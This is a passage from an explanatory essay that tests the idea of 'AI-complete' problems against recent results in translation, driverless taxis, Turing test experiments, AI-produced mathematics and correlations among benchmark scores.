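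The agencies' translations were in the top cluster for only six of 15 language pairs. They came second for English into Chinese, third for Czech and Russian, and fourth for Serbian. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model given just the text and an instruction to translate it, beat the other systems in 14 pairs.

These results may depend partly on who judged the translations. Kocmi and colleagues report where the agencies ranked in 13 of the language pairs. In six of those, the judges were professional translators or came from a pool of professional translators and linguists, and the agencies were in the top cluster five times. In the other seven, the judges were workers from a paid online platform or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students, and the agencies were in the top cluster once. The languages and agencies also differed, so this doesn't prove that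 professionals see faults that others miss, but it is a reason not to conclude that machines have overtaken translators. The organizers also warn that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a story that has no mistakes but has lost its author's voice.

Shipman wrote about translation from English into Chinese, and he thought that a computer that matched a top human translator on arbitrary texts had "probably achieved AI-completeness". The 2025 result comes close to his terms but doesn't quite meet them, because the human translations came from an agency working to a deadline, which isn't necessarily a top translator, and the test covered only four kinds of text. Algharb, rather than Gemini, had first place to itself. Its developers had made it by giving a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, further training in translation. Because that model was a general-purpose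 one, the result isn't a clear win for a narrow system, but it does suggest that the best translator need not be the most generally capable machine.

The results for smaller languages also show that translation quality depends heavily on something other than the general understanding that made people call translation AI-complete. In Icelandic, the human translation beat Gemini, the best machine, by 20 points out of 100. In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the top system averaged 11.5 points, although the judges there agreed with one another unusually little. Gemini can draw on the same facts about boxes and playpens in Icelandic as in Czech, but it was presumably trained on far less Icelandic. The gap in Icelandic doesn't show that Gemini lacks general intelligence, since a person who has barely studied Icelandic can't translate into it either.

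The systems also had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages. Automatic scoring was a poor measure of translation quality. It ranked one system first in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked that system considerably lower. With those reservations, translation between major languages is the clearest of the five cases in which a general-purpose system solved the problem, at least to the standard of ordinary professional work.

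### Driving

Most driving is routine, but drivers sometimes have to work out what a police officer's wave means, or guess that a child will follow a ball into the road. Each such situation is rare, but there are so many that one might conclude only a system with general understanding could handle them all. In an interview at the 2022 TED conference, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sells driver-assistance software, said that full self-driving depended on solving AI for the real world, because roads are designed for eyes and brains.

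Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020, using software that does nothing but drive. By the end of 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's researchers reported that year that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The figures come from the company, but crashes that serious are hard to hide.

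On the standard scale for automated driving, published by the engineering association SAE International, a Level 4 car drives itself under stated conditions and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. Waymo operates at Level 4. Its cars stay inside areas the company has mapped in detail, and none of those five regions has long, snowy winters. People who called driving AI-complete meant Level 5, so they can say Waymo has solved a different problem.

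They would be conceding a lot, though. Police officers, roadworks and children with footballs are common in San Francisco, and a fleet that drives tens of millions of miles there and elsewhere encounters a large share of the odd situations that people used as examples. A narrow system evidently handles most of them, often by slowing down or stopping, which is safe even when the system cannot interpret the situation.

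When a car's software is uncertain, it can also send a question to a person in a control room, who may confirm what the car has detected or suggest a route. Waymo says that these workers don't steer and that the software determines how to use their advice. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. Waymo also said that its cars had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually cross these junctions.

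Chow's objection to the film predictor also applies here to some extent. If the cars refer to humans the same rare situations that made driving look AI-complete, then Waymo has automated everything except the part in dispute. Shahaf and Amir's accounting would help settle this. If the number of questions sent to humans per thousand miles keeps falling as the service spreads to new cities and worse weather, a narrow system is gradually solving the open-ended problem. If it levels off, some part of driving may need more general understanding, or at least something these cars lack.

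| Problem | Result | What else the solver could do | How it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 | Nothing, but its methods worked for other games | Narrow system, in a problem limited by its rules |
| Visual question answering | 60% in 2016, with 48% possible from the question alone; 84% by 2022 | Early programs nothing; later models could write captions and read text | Partly a shortcut, then broader systems |
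| Winograd schemas | 90% in 2019, against about 95% for people | Little sign of wider common sense in the models trained for the test | Beat the proxy test; general-purpose models followed |
| Translation | Agencies in the top cluster for 6 of 15 language pairs in 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro could do many other tasks | General-purpose system, mainly in major languages |
| Driving | Driverless taxis in five US regions by the end of 2025 | Nothing | Narrow system, in mapped areas and with human help |

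## What do language models show about the argument?

Language models learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. With further training they can answer questions and hold a conversation. People most often applied the label "AI-complete" to understanding language and passing the Turing test, and language models now do enough of both for us to check the label against their results.

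### A five-minute test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, kept close to Turing's design. They released their first results in March 2025 and later added a longer test. The judge sees two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and both try to convince her they are human. After at most five minutes, she says which is the person. If she can't tell them apart, she should pick the machine about half the time.

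The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as human contestant. They played 1,023 games, typically exchanging eight messages in a little over four minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B each played with two different prompts. The plain prompt contained an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human, along with some background on the game and recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules.

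The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
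| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 73% of its five-minute games, and LLaMA won 56%. ELIZA served as a check on whether the judges were just guessing, which could also produce a score near 50%. They usually identified ELIZA, so they were paying at least some attention. In the 15-minute games, conversations lasted about 22 messages, and judges still did no better than chance against the two modern models.

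Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, when they would have done so about 50% of the time if they couldn't tell the two apart. The conversations therefore did contain differences, but the judges misread them. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each contestant with their own idea of a human, which a machine can match better than a real person does. They also wonder whether the human players would have done as well if they had been asked to play an introverted 19-year-old.

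Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The case for solution transfer and Yampolskiy's proof both relied on the judge being able to pose any problem as a question, but these judges mostly didn't pose problems. When they did consider knowledge, they often took ignorance as a sign of being human, and verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Answering a hard question with "I can't" could therefore help a machine pass.

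The weaker systems' scores are the best reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence. GPT-4o can translate a letter or write a short program and ELIZA can't do either, yet they won about equally often. Giving GPT-4.5 a description of a character also raised its score from 36% to 73% without making it better at other tasks. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't explain a win, because the machine has to seem more human than the person it is up against. That is a fair defence of the result, but it means that the test measures the ability to seem human, and they themselves propose reading it as a test of "humanlikeness". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

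### Longer tests and better judges

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, thought the experiment made it too easy for machines to pass. Players got no bonus for guessing correctly and took no quiz to check that they understood the rules, and switching between roles might have confused them. Nearly a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, which Rahimov and colleagues took as a sign of a problem with the experiment.

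They ran their own comparison of a simple test and a stricter one. In the simple test, each participant chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always a machine. In the stricter test, participants who had passed a quiz spent five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, and earned a bonus for a correct answer. The share of correct answers rose from 44% in the simple test to 71% in the stricter one when the model had a prompt telling it how to act human, and from 68% to 93% when it didn't.

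The conditions matter a lot, though Rahimov and colleagues changed several of them at once and had only about 30 judges in each strict condition. They used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMA model that Jones and Bergen tested. Catching such a small model is weak evidence that the same judges would have caught GPT-4.5. Rahimov and colleagues also cite an experiment with no time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but that model is also older than GPT-4.5.

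Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. They ran the test in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and they predicted that Finns would identify the machine. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were unsure. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could still be above chance, as high as nearly two-thirds. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant was also answering someone else's questions during that time, and judges asked only about five questions on average.

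Judges most often began by examining language, especially colloquial Finnish, and verdicts based on this were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they probed for known quirks of language models. The Finnish test also weakens Benjamin Bergen's point about needing human guidance, because Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the same description of the game that people received, asked it to write its own acting instructions, and added only a rule about answer length.

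A judge who knows the person being imitated has more evidence to use. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of them, using ten years of that person's messages, and asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. Thirteen picked the real author, which is too few to rule out guessing. But the participants had to discuss a set topic, such as how to defuse a bomb in a museum, and the rules discouraged personal questions that would have exposed the imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study in which imitations failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

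The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass a far more demanding test than any of these experiments. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview a machine and three people, spending two hours with each.

### Three ways to read the results

A believer in AI-completeness who accepts these results could conclude that human-level intelligence has arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say that it has. They argue that we should judge machines as we judge people, from accumulated evidence instead of one decisive test.

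Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes Chen and colleagues' three levels of evidence. Basic literacy and adequate conversation count as Turing-test level. The expert level requires a gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which Chen and colleagues don't demand for general intelligence because few people ever make them. They hold that the best models have reached the first two levels, and accuse sceptics of holding theories that "retreat before each new success".

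This is a better argument than the one from AI-completeness, because doing many different things is much stronger evidence of generality than doing one hard thing. It also doesn't require calling any task AI-complete. Its weakness is that it relies on conversation and exams, which suit a machine that learned from text. We take an olympiad medal as evidence of a teenager's general ability partly because we already know a lot about what else teenagers can do. We can't tell from a model's exam results whether it can run a small office for six months, so someone would have to test that. Chen and colleagues can answer that no person can do everything either, but a typical person can learn most ordinary jobs, and "human-level" usually implies at least that.

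Another possible conclusion is that the Turing test was never AI-complete. Segersven and Henttonen come close to saying this when they describe the test as one of "credible membership in a particular social world" rather than of a general ability to think. The best evidence for this view may be an incidental result from Rahimov and colleagues. In two-minute chats, their tiny model, given a prompt, persuaded 23 of 41 people that it was human, and nobody thinks it is near human-level intelligence.

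That seems to settle the matter for a two-minute chat, but not for longer tests. ELIZA, the only clearly narrow system in Jones and Bergen's experiment, lost. GPT-4.5 can do many things besides hold a conversation, so its success doesn't show that a good long conversation is possible without general intelligence.

Alternatively, the real problem may still be unsolved. Rahimov and colleagues take this view and want longer tests, expert judges, and tasks such as building a website. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes giving a machine and a skilled professional the same computer, with a browser and video calls, and several days of work designed by a judge. For example, the judge might train them as call-centre operators, then have them take calls and respond to feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as the professional.

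The argument for this view is that people applied the label to an open-ended ability, and five minutes of small talk tests very little of it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant his game as an illustration, and that the pioneers of AI never considered running it. One objection is that whoever sets the test can keep making it harder. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided this by writing down their terms 27 years before the deadline.

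Ng's test has a different drawback for our purposes. The judge may choose any work that someone can do at a computer, so a machine that reliably passed would have general intelligence, at least for computer work. We would have measured that intelligence directly, rather than inferring it from one solved problem.

The experiments best support a combination of the last two views. A short chat with a stranger never required general intelligence, and nobody has yet shown that a machine can pass a long, demanding version of the test.

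### Original mathematics

Chow's suggestion that first-rate, original mathematics is AI-complete is harder to dismiss, because using slang doesn't help a system prove a theorem. AI systems had made "significant autonomous contributions" to research mathematics by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives the example of the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane.

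We can't tell from one famous success how often such systems fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from the 652 that his website still listed as open, and he considered them difficult and important. Each would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it, which is roughly the standard Hirschorn discussed with Chow. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

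OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one for $218 in 15 hours and proved the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then let Astra make further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, and its total rose to five, at a cost of over $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts at it, once for only $47, while 172 attempts at other problems produced no solutions.

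Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and a mathematician with three days for each would very probably have solved none. We can't conclude from this that Astra is better than mathematicians, because the set leaves out every Erdős problem that people had already solved. The Lean requirement also makes the task harder for the models. An AI proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

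On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about one in eleven of the problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which has not endorsed the findings.

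OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. A Lean proof is strong evidence that an argument is correct, but it can't show that the result is new or important.

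When a language model appears to solve an open problem, the solution may not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing papers that Bloom, whose website lists the problems, had missed. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

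The 68 problems provide a partial check on the October manuscripts, since Bloom had picked them as open and important before OpenAI published anything. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of them as solved, many through OpenAI's release, and linked to the Lean proofs. There is fairly little doubt that those results are correct and important. Mathematicians still need to read most of the other manuscripts, which may take a while. In ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

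Chow's candidate is therefore partly solved. Machines can now settle some important questions that mathematicians have posed. But original mathematics also includes deciding which questions to ask and explaining the answers so that other people can use them, and these results show much less about whether machines can do that.

The same article notes that because people see mathematics as very difficult, success at research mathematics may make AGI seem near, and that this impression could help OpenAI before its planned stock-market launch. devi complained about this inference from shared difficulty in 2014.

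### What carried over

The history of language models fits method transfer better than any other meaning of "equivalent". In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Other researchers soon trained transformers to predict many kinds of text. The same design then worked for images, once programmers cut them into patches and fed in the patches like words.

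Programming is the clearest example of a method transferring from one problem to another, as in Chow's definition. In 2021 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which wrote fluent English, solved essentially none of 164 short programming exercises. A similar model with further training on public code solved 29%. The finished system for writing English was therefore little use for programming, but the method used to build it worked well. Today's models are closer to solution transfer, since one system accepts questions on nearly any subject, but this is largely because their developers trained them on nearly every subject.

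Mathematical ability came later and required further training, in which developers gave models problems with checkable answers and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems intended only for top experts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that general-purpose models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reproduced one of Astra's earlier results in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, the methods don't depend on the peculiarities of one system, although it helps to know in advance that a problem can be solved.

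Meta released LLaMA-3.1-405B in July 2024, when machines still struggled with school mathematics, yet it passed the 15-minute Turing test. This counts against the claim that passing a Turing test presupposes expert-level intelligence. Most adults can't do research mathematics either, so these limits don't place LLaMA below a typical adult. But it would have been badly wrong to infer from LLaMA's conversation that it could do whatever the best humans can do.

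Language has now passed the test Chow used to rule out tic-tac-toe and Othello, since methods developed for text led, with a lot of extra training, to some original mathematics. It is the first of the old candidates to pass so clearly. This may be partly because, as Shapiro pointed out, people have put almost everything they know into language, which makes text unusually good training material for other tasks.

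Surviving one test does not make language AI-complete, because Chow's definition requires the methods to work for *any* problem that takes intelligence. So far they have worked best where developers had a huge number of examples or an automatic check, such as running a program or verifying a proof. His other candidate, writing a great novel, has plenty of examples but no such check. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which readers preferred literary texts by language models to ones by human experts, but a text that pleases readers in a study is still far from being a great novel like *Middlemarch*.

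Whether a method transfers to other problems may also depend more on the method than on the problem it first solved. Little carried over from the early chess engines and rather more from AlphaZero, though both played chess. If a method works on nearly every problem, whichever one it solves first will look AI-complete by Chow's definition, so we can't be sure that the methods behind language models transfer because of anything particular to language.

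Bostrom expected that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would already have human-level AI, or be "but a very short step" from it. If models understood language that well by early 2025, they did not yet have human-level intelligence, because they needed further training to do research mathematics. That step took a year or two, which is short compared with the 75 years since Turing's paper. If models still don't understand language as well as an adult, then they started producing original mathematics before they had solved language, and language was not the obstacle that Bostrom's sentence suggests. Either way, the step to mathematics was short because software such as Lean can check proofs automatically, and many of the other things that people do at work can't be checked this way.

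## Does success at one hard task predict success at the others?

Even if no hard task requires all the others, a machine that is good at one may still be likely to be good at others. This is the weakest claim that "AI-complete" could stand for, and the easiest to check, because researchers have run thousands of language models on the same tests. A model's high score on one test does predict high scores on others, but this doesn't imply that a machine at human level on one task is near human level on the rest.

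### One number for many tests

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. To look for this pattern in machines, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and about 0 if the tests are unrelated.

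If the correlations are high, a single number for each model can replace most of the table. Factor analysis and principal component analysis both find the number that best reproduces the differences between models, and give the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for. With ten unrelated tests and many models, that share would be a little over 10%. For people who take a broad set of mental tests, it is usually 40 to 50%.

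Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

The 12 tests covered a narrow range of abilities, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Nine used questions from the same multiple-choice exam, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions, and probably reflects noise more than two separate abilities. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have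 inflated their factor, but they point out that even people's scores on purely verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern in 77 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across eight tests, and three components for about 97%. Using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they worked out how scores on simple tests relate to success at tasks that require a series of actions. They then accurately predicted GPT-4's performance at those tasks from its simple test scores. A believer in AI-completeness wants to make a similar inference, from success at some tasks to success at a different one. But this prediction used several scores instead of one decisive success, and the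 programming scores mattered most.

Studies disagree about how many factors there are. Ruan and colleagues cite an analysis by Burnell and colleagues in which it took three factors to account for 82% of the variation in scores on another set of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten tests, and reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation. It treats this result partly as a criticism of the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

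Epoch AI has used a wider range of tests. Its *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on two tests. The correlation is nearly as high for tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as for tests of the same kind. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* kept only tests created since 2023 and found that the first component accounted for about half the variation, which is close to the figure for people.

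### Why the scores rise together

A high correlation can appear even when being good at one task does nothing for the other. Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Year | Translation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between translation and mathematics scores is 0.92, and a single number per model accounts for 96% of the variation in them. Yet in each year, the model that translates better is worse at mathematics. If we know only that a model translates well, we can infer that it is recent and therefore probably good at mathematics too. But if we had to choose between the two 2025 models for a mathematical job, the one that translates worse would be the better choice.

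Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test, so results spanning many years tend to show high correlations between tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores across 19 models and five tests. He then tried to remove the effect of time by estimating what each model should have scored given its release date, and analysing only how far its actual score was above or below that estimate. One component still accounted for 77% of the variation. Models that did well for their date on one test therefore tended to do well for their date on the others, so release dates explain only part of the correlation.

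Other shared causes remain after this correction, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training computation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. More training computation raises most scores at once, much as a good school might raise a child's marks in both French and chemistry without French helping with chemistry.

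Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% once developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The last figure comes from only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a change. Correlations also tend to fall when the models in a group have similar scores, even if their abilities have not changed.

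The Epoch AI analysis describes two possible explanations for the general factor, and the scores would be much the same under either. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it make their models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything.

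The second component of the analysis gives a little evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at computer-use or multi-step tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming tasks of this kind, and its models' advanced mathematics had not improved as much. The component was borderline significant, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

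The argument from AI-completeness is affected if scores on different tasks are correlated only because of how companies train their models. In that case, a good translation score predicts a good mathematics score only as long as companies keep training their models on both. A company could break the pattern by building a system for one problem alone, as DeepMind did with Go.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

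General ability is hard to measure over several years because tests become too easy. Recent models get nearly full marks on the exams that challenged models in 2021, and the older models never took the newest tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 tests into a single scale. If an old model and a new one have no tests in common, they can still be compared through a third model that took some of each one's tests.

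The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as C moves away from D. For example, Epoch estimates that two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have about the same difficulty, 145.4, but that the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

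The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's general ability. Its good fit to the data supports that assumption for the tests Epoch uses, but a "general" index can include only abilities that somebody has tested. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to calculate a separate cybersecurity score. Developers can also train models for particular tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the index may therefore overestimate some models.

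The ECI scale has no built-in mark for human level. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and it describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number". A ten-point gap is also hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the statistical model, so even if somebody marked human level on the scale, the number of points left wouldn't directly measure how much work remained.

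### Where human level falls

Researchers have found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer. A dog that does well on one test tends to do well on others, but this doesn't show that dogs are near human level. The factor describes differences among members of a group, and a group can have one at any level of ability. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for this pattern of correlations between tests. Under that definition, a group of quite weak models could have AGI, so the term would no longer mean what it does in arguments about AI-completeness.

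Even if models' scores on different tasks were perfectly correlated, we couldn't infer from the correlation when machines will match people on every task. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on an exam, and 5, 15 and 25 at running errands in an unfamiliar town, which is a correlation of exactly 1. A typical person scores 70 on the exam and 95 on the errands. The second model matches that person on the exam and the third does better, but both are far worse at errands. An exam score that goes with being able to run errands in people therefore needn't do so in models.

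The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, tried to put people and models on the same scale by adding human test-takers to an index like Epoch's. Most people get nearly everything right on some visual and abstract puzzles but do no better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite. In Epoch's formula, each test-taker has one capability score, C, and the one with the higher C has the higher expected score on every test. One score each can't fit both results, because the person would need the higher C to fit the puzzle results and the model would need it to fit the GPQA results.

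The Policy Lab therefore used four numbers for each test-taker. By late August 2026, the best models outscored every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. The Lab cautions that this mostly reflects how much the models can recall, since models had led on this scale since 2023. On long practical tasks, the best models had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts.

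The details are uncertain. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and tests contained scores, and the analysis needed extra assumptions to reach an answer, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every scale. Even then, four of its ten runs gave a different result, with the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles. But the mismatch that made the Lab give up on a single scale is visible in the raw scores, so it doesn't depend on those assumptions.

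### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) starts from human abilities instead of correlations between models. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a system out of ten on each of ten broad abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
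| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Ilić and Gignac mostly tested those first three abilities. The strong general factor they found therefore describes the human abilities at which language models are best, and provides little evidence about the rest.

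The total is harder to interpret than the separate scores. Giving each ability ten points is convenient, but nothing shows that storing memories matters exactly as much as hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90 in total but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. At work, it could be brilliant but would have to be told every morning what the company does. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and later models would probably score higher, at least for reasoning about new problems.

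Memory is still a weakness of language models. Conversations with users usually don't change a released model's parameters. Products work around this by saving notes or searching old conversations, which helps with facts such as a user's address but is a poor substitute for months of experience in a job.

The definition deliberately excludes physical skill, so a system could score all 100 points and be unable to tie a shoelace. This exclusion is reasonable if "intelligence" means cognitive ability, but a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine could do every job people do.

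Reliability is another gap, and an average score alone can hide it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability together with task length. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

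Workers need to complete more than half of their assignments to keep a job, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In METR's original 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. This approach doesn't depend on any single task, so it doesn't require identifying an AI-complete problem first. However, it is limited by the choice of tasks, since a long horizon in software doesn't establish a long horizon in nursing.

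### ARC-AGI: a test built to resist narrow solutions

In 2019, François Chollet argued that developers can achieve a high score on a fixed task with enough training data, and he published a test now called ARC-AGI alongside the argument. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle and require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects, so specialist knowledge doesn't help.

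Language models did badly at these puzzles for years, but in 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original version. Thórisson and colleagues had predicted that any standard set of tests would become obsolete as systems improved and would "fall victim to specialists on the test". ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs ARC-AGI, has responded by releasing harder versions.

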